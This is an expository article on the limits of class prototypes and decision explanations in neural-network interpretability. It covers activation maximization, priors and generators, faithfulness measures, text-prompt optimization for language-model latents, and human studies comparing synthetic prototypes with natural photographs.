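# The limits of class prototypes and decision explanations in interpreting neural networks

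## What a class prototype and a decision explanation are

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values that an automatic training procedure sets from examples. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 62 million of these values. Nobody writes the rules a neural network follows, and reading its values one by one does not show what they do together.

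A class prototype is an input that researchers synthesize or pick from real data and offer as typical of what a classifier treats as a horse, a tumour or a spam message. A decision explanation explains why the classifier gave a particular output for a particular input, such as a photograph or a loan application. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) produced both from a single image classifier. They synthesized a picture for each of several categories, "not specific to any particular image", and mapped the pixels in individual photographs that most affected the score.

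Decision explanations can also be required by law. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret the rules as requiring these reasons to accurately reflect the basis of the decision, including when a machine-learning model made it.

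### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one number for each of its categories. For a photograph, the list holds the brightness of every pixel in every colour. A neural network passes this list through a sequence of layers, each made up of many units (also called neurons or, in image networks, channels). A single unit does very little. It multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function ρ:

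a_j = ρ(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j)

Here a_i is the output of unit i in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight on the connection from i to j, and b_j is the bias. The result, a_j, is unit j's activation for that input. A common choice for ρ is max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. With this ρ, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5, a unit that receives 1 and 0.5 computes 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 and outputs 1. If it receives 0 and 0.5, the sum is −1 and it outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

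The last layer has one unit per category. The network of Simonyan and colleagues, which learned from 1.2 million photographs, ended in 1,000 such units. The activation of one of them is the class score S_c. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

If a network assigns horse, cow and car scores of 5, 3 and 1, the softmax gives horse a probability of about 87%. If the cow score rises to 5 and the horse score stays the same, the probability of horse drops to about 50%, although nothing in the picture counts less towards "horse" than before. Simonyan and colleagues worked with scores because a procedure that raises the probability of a class can succeed merely by lowering the scores of the others. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) maps the evidence for scores and for probabilities on photographs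 whose most likely categories are similar, such as breeds of dog. The maps for each breed's score look nearly the same, while the maps for the probabilities look rather different. An explanation of why the network chose a category can therefore describe the evidence for that category alone or the evidence that favours it over the others.

Almost every method also uses the gradient, the rate at which an output changes with each input value. For each pixel of an image, it is how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the gradient for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. In a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every picture. In a deep network, the gradient differs from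 picture to picture and describes how the score responds only to small changes in the given picture.

That limits what the gradient can explain. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car.

### Two definitions

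In the same tutorial, Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that a person can make sense of. The last-layer unit for "boat" is abstract because it gives only a number. People can make sense of pictures and sentences, but not of the long lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model or of sequences of undocumented symbols. A prototype is an interpretation in this sense. Activation maximization is one way to produce it, by adjusting an input until the chosen score is as high as possible.

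An explanation is the collection of features, in a form people can interpret, that contributed to a network's decision on a given example. For example, if a network labels a photograph "boat", the explanation can be a heatmap that shows the pixels supporting that label in red. The features can be whole regions, single pixels, the colour components of a pixel, or the words of a text. Explaining a decision by giving every feature a score is called feature attribution.

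These are working definitions, and other authors use the terms differently. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) found no consensus on what interpretability means. They treat it as a synonym of explainability and count prototypes as one type of explanation among several. They also point out that a heatmap is only a mask over an input, and that the person looking at it adds the explanation "the model chose this label because it focused on that part", usually without noticing.

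### A claim about a class and a claim about a case

A prototype of the class "horse" is meant to show what kind of input the network classifies as a horse, while an explanation of the label on one photograph applies only to that photograph. Either can be correct and still mislead people about the classifier.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a clear example in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One of their classifiers used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes an image statistically. It was not a neural network, but the same reasoning applies. The classifier recognized horses with excellent accuracy, but for some photographs the heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images carried this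 tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network they tuned on the same collection responded to the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed.

They then grouped the heatmaps of all the horse pictures by similarity and found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies. It responded to a horse with its rider, hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. A single prototype could not represent all of these. A picture of a horse and rider would fit many cases but leave out the tag. Even an accurate explanation of one untagged photograph would not reveal that a tag on a picture of a car is enough to produce "horse". Averaging many explanations does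 not solve the problem either. Some images of ships are classified by the wheelhouse, others by the sails or the bow, and the average of their heatmaps highlights the centre of the image.

Neural networks can have the same problem. The network in this study recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding, the strips that software adds to make a photograph square, because the borders of aeroplane pictures are mostly plain blue sky. The researchers missed this when they went through the heatmaps by hand, and discovered it when they grouped the heatmaps.

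Montavon and colleagues note that if a class covers several separate kinds of input, no single prototype fully represents it. One can look for a prototype near a particular input by penalizing distance from that input, but as the penalty grows, the prototype turns into a copy of the input and carries no information. At that point it makes more sense to use a decision explanation, which identifies the features of the input that make it a member of the class. Zhang and colleagues also describe a gradual transition from global to local explanations, with methods in between that explain a group of similar inputs together.

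### Faithfulness and plausibility

A reader may have no way to notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which many earlier papers had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that the worst case may be an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model.

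Such explanations can arise without any intent to deceive. Developers can attach a text generator to a classifier and train it on human-written justifications. This training rewards sentences that resemble those justifications, but it does not guarantee that they are connected to the computation behind the prediction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, see the same pattern in chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Training teaches the model to produce words alongside a process, and readers take those words for a report on it.

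Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the answers with highlighted content words will make better decisions, even though those words had nothing to do with the model's reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this kind of benefit as a third quality, utility, to be judged separately from plausibility and faithfulness.

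By this argument, opinions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful, but experiments could still provide some. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes showing an observer a model's answer to a question, with or without the model's explanation, and asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a closely related question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. The punctuation trick should fail this test because random highlights don't help the observer predict the model's next output.

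An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out and will not match the computation on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a certain model, task or range of inputs. Researchers also measure faithfulness in ways that conflict. One measure keeps only the words that an explanation picks out and checks whether the model's output stays the same, while another deletes those words and checks whether the output falls. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. On their view, neither measure has to be mistaken, because the general requirement to represent the model's behaviour accurately leaves choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare. Those choices have to be justified by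 how the explanation will be used. A clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a bank that drafts a refusal letter may justifiably choose differently.

### What "why" means for a model

Words such as "contributed" and "led to" are causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the basic idea of these theories is that a causal claim can be restated as a conditional of the form "if the first event had not occurred, the second would not have occurred." On this view, saying that a network labelled a photograph "horse" because of the mane means that the label would have been different without the mane. That claim is less definite than it seems, because an altered photograph has to show something in place of the mane, and the output may depend on what replaces it.

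Researchers can rerun a neural network, which they cannot do with a historical event. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, describes a network as a causal model in which the properties of the input come from outside and the layers and outputs are variables that the network's equations determine. Anyone with access to the network can intervene by setting one of those variables to another value while leaving the other equations unchanged, and then observe the output.

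Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow a ladder of claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is for claims that A goes along with B, the middle rung is for claims that changing A changes B, and the top rung is for claims that changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence for a claim on one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. A pattern of activations in one layer may predict refusals, but an earlier layer may be causing both the pattern and the refusals. If researchers overwrite the activations and refusals become rarer or more frequent, they have shown an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new attempts to trick the model.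 A decision explanation concerns one input, so it naturally belongs on the top rung, where evidence is hardest to get.

Šekrst and Geld take an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025 as their model of good practice. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of its internal activations suggested that a feature corresponding to "Texas" became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". This test is persuasive because it did not rely on the explanation and could have refuted it. One weakness, which Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, is that the features came from a second network built to imitate the first.

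### The two-switch unit

Philosophers have spent decades on cases that the simple conditional cannot handle, and a tiny function is enough to produce one:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

The inputs x1 and x2 can be treated as switches that are either off (0) or on (1). The function returns 0 when both are off and 1 when one is on. When both are on, the sum is 2, but the minimum caps the output at 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, built this function from ordinary network parts, with a unit h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) followed by an output 1 − h. They used it to criticize methods for scoring inputs.

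When both switches are on, the output is 1. It would still have been 1 if only x1 had been off, or only x2. By the simple conditional, then, neither switch caused the output, although it would have been 0 with both off. This is called overdetermination. Each of several causes is enough by itself, so removing any one of them makes no difference.

The example is small but realistic. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes a test of Inception, a large image classifier, on copies of a photograph with pixel intensities scaled from zero up to their real values. The output for the winning category levelled off before the intensities reached those values. The softmax could not be the whole cause, because the class scores that feed into it also levelled off, as did the activations of intermediate layers. According to the paper, this flattening begins once the network has learned the relevant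 features adequately, so better training does not remove it.

Real inputs to the two-switch unit take only the values 0 and 1, but the formula also returns a number for x1 = 0.4 or x1 = 50. A method that varies the inputs freely can reach such points. Its results there are true of the formula, but they don't describe the unit's response to any real input.

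## Synthesizing a prototype by optimizing an input

Activation maximization, unlike training, keeps a network's weights fixed and changes the input until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) credits the idea to Erhan and colleagues, who proposed it in 2009 and tried it on shallow networks. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used it to visualize the classes of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

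### Climbing the class score

The basic procedure is short:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the class score S_c.
3. Backpropagate from the score to the pixels to get the gradient.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score, then return to step 2.

In symbols, step 4 is x ← x + η · ∂S_c/∂x, where x is the image and η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the loop 1,000 times. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros instead of noise. They had trained their network on photographs centred on zero, so an image of zeros corresponds to the average photograph. They added that average back at the end to make the result viewable.

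The search ends at a local maximum, an image whose score no small change can increase. A search that starts from different noise may end at a different image, and neither image necessarily has the highest possible score.

### Grey pictures and pixel noise

Nothing in these four steps keeps the image close to anything a camera could record. In a linear classifier, the score goes on rising for as long as the pixels move along the weights. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the pixel values. Montavon and colleagues write the objective as

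max over x of: log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives class c for the image x, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues use the same penalty but replace the log probability with the class score.

The formula explains why the results look grey. At the maximum, the pull of the class and the pull of the penalty cancel out at every pixel i, which gives

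x_i = (1/2λ) · ∂ log p(c | x)/∂x_i

A pixel moves away from zero only as far as doing so still raises the probability of the class. Most pixels make little difference to the class, so they stay at zero, which is mid-grey or the average photograph. Montavon and colleagues describe the typical result as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. The network responds strongly to this image, but it often looks unnatural.

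The penalty is also a poor measure of how natural an image looks. It is high for bright snow or a dark night sky, although both are common in photographs, and low for faint noise, which the search tends to produce. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the gradient often has large components in high-frequency directions, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas natural images consist mostly of smooth variation. The same sensitivity to high-frequency patterns makes adversarial examples possible, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's label. Gradient ascent can produce these too. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Buhrmester, Münch and Arens, 2019) reproduces artificial images from earlier work that people cannot recognize but that a leading classifier of the time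 confidently labelled as familiar objects.

Several techniques partly reduce noise in the synthesized image without using a model of real images. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes total variation, the amount of difference between neighbouring pixels, and randomly pads, shifts, scales, rotates and crops the image before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect after a shift, so adding one does little to improve the optimization objective.

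Zhu and Cangelosi describe the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier representation) and optimize the waves instead of the pixels, so each step adjusts a pattern across the whole image. A stricter version, magnitude-constrained optimization, appears in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025). This method fixes the strength of every wave at a level typical of natural images and lets the search change only where the waves line up.

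With the Fourier method, Zhu and Cangelosi obtained red and black spotted patterns for "ladybug" from four networks. MobileNet, the smallest, tended to give clusters of repeated ladybugs. ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave diffuse shapes without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute these differences to the networks' designs, but they judged the pictures by eye and ran a separate optimization for each network, so some of the differences could come from how well each optimization worked.

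### A model of the data in place of the penalty

A more principled repair replaces the penalty with a second model, trained on real data, that assigns a high density p(x) to inputs resembling that data:

max over x of: log p(c | x) + log p(x)

Montavon and colleagues call the second model an expert. Bayes' rule shows what the sum means:

log p(x | c) = log p(c | x) + log p(x) − log p(c)

The last term does not depend on x, so maximizing the other two gives the most likely input for the class, provided that both models are accurate. The earlier objective, with its grey-image penalty, is a special case that uses a very poor model of images, because −λ‖x‖² is, up to a constant, the log density of a Gaussian centred on zero in which every pixel varies independently.

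One expert that Montavon and colleagues suggest for simple data is the Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine:

log p(x) = Σ_j log(1 + exp(w_j·x + b_j)) − ½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

The quadratic term pulls the input towards the centre and accounts for which pixels usually vary together. Each term in the sum is larger when the input contains a pattern w_j learned from the data. Natural photographs need more complex models.

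A better density model does not guarantee a more typical prototype. In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019), a density model trained on handwritten digits gave its highest values to images of the digit 1, even after the researchers had removed every 1 from its training data. Images of a 1 are mostly black, so they lie close to many other digits. Among photographs, pictures with a plain blue background and a very small object got the highest values.

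*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes the same effect in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Searching for their most likely images produced blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. So if a prototype of "aeroplane" shows a small shape on empty blue, the emptiness may come from the density model, even if the classifier responds to wings.

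### Searching inside an image generator

Some models can produce realistic images without providing a usable density. A generator g takes a short list of random numbers, called a code z, and turns it into an image g(z). In a generative adversarial network, g learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Montavon and colleagues describe how Nguyen and colleagues put such a generator in front of the classifier and searched for a code instead of an image:

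max over z of: log p(c | g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

The gradient runs back through the classifier, then through the generator, to the code. When the search finishes, the prototype is x* = g(z*). The generator's training codes come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the penalty on ‖z‖² here favours common codes rather than grey pixels. Montavon and colleagues caution that a common code does not necessarily produce a common image.

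One experiment compared the three approaches on handwritten digits, using a small three-layer network. One search penalized distance from the average image of the digit, another used a Boltzmann machine as the expert, and the last used a generator. Only the expert and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits. The network assigned every prototype to its class with full certainty, so its confidence could not be used to tell the realistic prototypes from the others.

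Later methods use diffusion models as the generator. *DiG-IN* (2023) optimizes the inputs to a diffusion model so that the finished image has a chosen effect on one or more classifiers. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion until the generated image strongly activates the chosen units, which produces both an image and a description in words.

### How much the prior should decide

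The penalty, the density model and the generator are all priors, meaning that they define in advance which inputs count as plausible. If the prior is too weak, the search can end far from any real data, as with the unrecognizable images. Montavon and colleagues point out that if the prior is too strong, the search essentially maximizes p(x) and the classifier hardly affects the result.

They recommend different strengths of prior for different purposes. Someone checking a classifier for faults should avoid an overfitted prior, which can hide them, and a prior that only favours natural colours may be enough. Someone trying to learn about a class that the network already recognizes correctly should worry more about a weak prior, which can lead to inputs that do not represent the class.

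If a generator had learned from pictures without the source tag found in the horse photographs, a search through its codes could produce excellent horses but would be unlikely to produce the tag, even for a classifier that relied on it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), discussing magnitude-constrained images, argues that realistic images are not necessarily effective explanations and that a picture may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal a spurious feature. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reviews experiments in which synthetic images explained units hardly better than natural images that activate them strongly.

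Prototypes made with strong priors can still reveal some of a classifier's faults. *Diffexplainer* (2024) presents a diffusion-made prototype of "ostrich" that emphasizes the legs, and images for "dog sled", "bee" and "flagpole" that its researchers read as signs of bias in the classifier. A single image cannot show whether the emphasis comes from the classifier or from the generator, which might draw ostriches that way for any classifier. *DiG-IN* controls for this better by searching for images on which two classifiers disagree about a class. Because the same generator serves both classifiers, it cannot alone explain the disagreement. The researchers used this method to find systematic errors in a classifier built from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but it can find only errors that show up in images the generator can draw.

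### Classes with several forms

The first section gave one reason why a single prototype cannot represent a class with several kinds of members. Another is that gradient ascent climbs only one peak of the score. If the score has separate peaks for ships seen from the side and ships seen from the front, the search reaches one without revealing that the other exists.

Optimizing an input can also blend different aspects of a class into a single picture, as Simonyan and colleagues noticed in their class images. A score that adds up evidence can rise when more evidence appears, even if no real photograph would contain all of it. The clusters of ladybugs from MobileNet may have the same cause.

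The usual remedy is to make several prototypes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced multifaceted feature visualization in 2016. As Zhu and Cangelosi describe it, the method produces a separate image for each type of input that activates a unit. Units near the output often responded to several types, such as different views of an object. Running the search from many random starts also helps, but it does not show how many peaks the search missed.

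### A prototype for the two-switch unit

The two-switch unit, f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), is simple enough that we can work out its prototype exactly. Without a penalty, every point with x1 + x2 of at least 1 is a maximum, because the output is 1 at all of them. These points include the real inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but also (0.7, 0.3) and (50, −20). Gradient ascent returns the first one it reaches. From (0.4, 0), it raises both inputs equally and stops at about (0.7, 0.3). From (0.9, 0.3), it does not move, because the gradient there is zero.

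With the penalty, the objective becomes min(1, x1 + x2) − λ(x1² + x2²). Let s stand for x1 + x2. For any given s, the penalty is smallest when the two inputs are equal, at s/2 each, and it then amounts to λs²/2. That leaves

min(1, s) − λs²/2

When s is above 1, the output cannot grow but the penalty does, so the objective falls as s increases. When s is below 1, the objective's slope is 1 − λs, which is positive for any λ between 0 and 1. The only maximum is therefore at s = 1, the point (½, ½). The values for λ = 0.1 are as follows.

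| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The prototype is an input that never occurs, since a switch is either on or off. It also suggests that the unit needs a moderate amount of both inputs, when either one is enough. A larger penalty makes the prototype worse. For λ = 2, the maximum moves to (¼, ¼), where the output is only ½.

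A density model removes the impossible input but introduces a different distortion. Suppose 50% of real inputs are (1, 0), 20% are (0, 1), 10% are (1, 1) and 20% are (0, 0), and a perfect density model gives every other point a probability of zero. Maximizing log f(x) + log p(x) then selects (1, 0). The output is the same at all three inputs with a switch on, so p(x) alone determines which of them is selected. Someone who saw only this prototype would conclude that the first switch matters and the second does not, although both have the same effect on the unit's output.

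### When the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Step 4 of the procedure has no direct equivalent for tokens, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, which gradient ascent can adjust. But the adjusted embedding usually matches no real token. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites earlier work in which replacing the optimized embeddings with the nearest real tokens could leave the activation low.

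They used the gradient to guide the replacement of whole tokens, a technique they took from research on prompts that break a model's safety training. The search begins with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each. One backward pass estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the objective at each position in a prompt. The algorithm makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by one of the 512 most promising candidates for its position. It then runs the model on the variants, keeps the best ones and repeats the cycle 300 times. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds it discards all the prompts but one and continues from that one.

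Prompts optimized only for activation are gibberish, the textual counterpart of pixel noise. The objective for a prompt t of n tokens therefore includes a reward for fluency:

L(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1 … t_{i−1})

Here f(t) is the activation of the chosen unit, and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The sum is the log probability of the whole text, so this is the log p(x) repair again, with a language model as the expert. Thompson and colleagues give each of the eight places in the population its own λ, between 0.1 and 10, so the user receives prompts ranging from fluent ones with weak activation to strange ones with strong activation.

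In 60 runs of the search on one unit in the language model Pythia-12B, nearly all the prompts that pushed the unit's activation above 5 contained phrases such as "for example", "i.e." or the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which activated the unit strongly and would be hard to find in ordinary text. Below an activation of 5, the unit responded to many unrelated prompts, so the label "example unit" describes only its strongest responses. The best activation in a single run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start, so a single run could have missed the pattern.

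Later work has mostly targeted sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number, called a latent, stands for one concept. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) assembled 205 latents from two language models and added two ways for the search to escape dead ends. One periodically asks GPT-4o to write new variations on the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second language model rewrite most of the rest.

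When only prompts about as fluent as human writing are counted, the variant with rewriting beat the original search on 60% of the latents and the strongest examples from real text on 97%. Some of its prompts also corrected published descriptions of the latents. One latent seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another had a misleading description and responded mostly to the number "1".

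*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) first builds prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, then improves them by swapping tokens, some of them chosen with the gradient. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they do not all become minor variations of one solution. In tests on 486 latents from the model Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than plain gradient-guided swapping on 70% of the latents, and a higher activation than the method of Thompson and colleagues on 79%.

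Plain swapping also beat the method of Thompson and colleagues on 63% of latents in this comparison, but it lost to that method on 92% in the test by Graham and colleagues. The results probably differ mainly because of the scoring. Graham and colleagues excluded prompts outside their fluency range, which removed most of the prompts that plain swapping produced, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency.

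Cardoso and colleagues also questioned whether fluency is worth pursuing. They added a fluency penalty to plain swapping and found that larger penalties lowered the activations. Three raters, including one author, scored prompts for 60 latents by how clearly each prompt showed the pattern its latent responds to. The penalty made no significant difference to these scores. Prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer, and those that activated a latent more than the strongest example from real text were mostly easy to interpret, even when they were not fluent.

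However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each latent and examples from real text. Their scores show that people can recognize a known pattern in a gibberish prompt, which is easier than discovering an unknown one from the prompt alone.

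## Tests of synthesized prototypes against natural inputs

A harder test than the one Cardoso and colleagues gave their raters is to show people only the prototype and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new inputs. The first section described the same idea for decision explanations. Photographs that strongly activate the unit are an obvious alternative to prototypes, and anyone can find them by running a large collection of images through the network.

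### Picking the photograph that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on Inception-V1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They made their synthetic images with a popular method from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), which adds noise-reducing techniques to gradient ascent.

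In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one from a unit's strongest responses in ImageNet and one from its weakest. The participant chose the photograph that activates the unit strongly, rated their confidence and then learned the answer. Guessing would be right half the time. In some trials, the two photographs appeared between nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These references were either synthetic images or real photographs from the two extremes. Other trials had no references.

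The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references they were close to chance. The photographs were meant only as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Participants who knew this kind of network did no better than the others. When participants saw just one strongly activating image per unit, which is how publications often present prototypes, accuracy fell to about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. The choice of units did not explain the gap between synthetic images and photographs. Participants did only slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, and the difference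 was not significant, although critics had suspected that published prototypes look clear because researchers pick the clearest ones.

One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, since participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. They add that advocates of synthetic images consider their independence from natural images a strength, because it supposedly lets them show more precisely what a unit responds to. That independence did not help in this task. The experiment did not test other uses of synthetic images, such as comparing two networks. The researchers also designed it to maximize participants' performance, so the 82% accuracy is closer to an upper limit than to what someone would achieve with ordinary photographs.

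### Covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images are also supposed to have the advantage of containing only what raises a unit's activation. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs that activate an eye unit will show whole faces and leave the viewer unsure which part matters. If synthetic images avoid this problem, they should be especially useful for predicting how changing a photograph will affect the activation.

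In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered by a plain colour. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

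The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned each of them to one kind of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no references

Participants with synthetic images were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those with no references. Participants with the other three kinds of reference scored between 66% and 67%, so synthetic images had no significant advantage over any other kind. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

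People can reach 60% accuracy without seeing any references because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the copy with its main object uncovered was right about 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose covered patch had less varied pixels, such as plain sky. The synthetic images improved on these rules by only about four percentage points. The covered square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always isolate the part that drove the unit. A finer intervention might separate the kinds of reference better.

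### More networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used the same network, and most of the techniques for making synthetic images had been tuned on it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the photograph-picking task on nine networks, testing 767 units with more than 1,900 online participants. They collected over 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

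Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network tested, and the newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images worked considerably better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for the same design with ordinary training, though photographs were still far more helpful. This fits the previous section's explanation that gradient ascent tends to produce adversarial noise, since there are fewer ways for it to do so in a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

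The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They kept the same references but drew the photographs to be judged from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, where a photograph still activates the unit more than about 99% of the others do. Accuracy with synthetic references dropped close to chance. Accuracy with photographs as references also fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test synthetic images. The harder photographs did not seem to produce a separate kind of response, because each unit's activations formed a single distribution that thinned out smoothly towards the top. Participants had learned something about what activates a unit most strongly, but rather little about its ordinary behaviour.

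Better synthetic images might close some of the gap. *VITAL* (2025) presents a method that brings synthetic images closer to the distribution of real ones. In a study, 58 participants judged how well an image fitted a given word and how well it matched photographs that strongly activate an inner unit, and described an image in a few words. The new images were easier to understand than those made with magnitude-constrained optimization, which the paper calls the best earlier method for inner units. The new method also did better in a second study, in which participants chose among options.

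The paper acknowledges that the first of these tasks is the most biased, because the word tells participants what they should see. Ratings of how well an image matches a word or some photographs are also weak evidence of whether it is a better aid to prediction than the photographs, and synthetic images had done worse in that comparison.

### Following a synthetic image through the layers

Synthetic images often activate a unit far more than any photograph does. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts human brain activity and optimized an image to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. The model predicted a response about four times as high for this image as for a portrait photograph. The paper concludes that the search found an input that fits the model's tuning better than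 photographs can, not that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

A high activation therefore does not show that the network processes a synthetic image the way it processes natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) designed a test of this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using class units in the last layer of Inception-V1 because it is clear what such units should respond to. If a synthetic image shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

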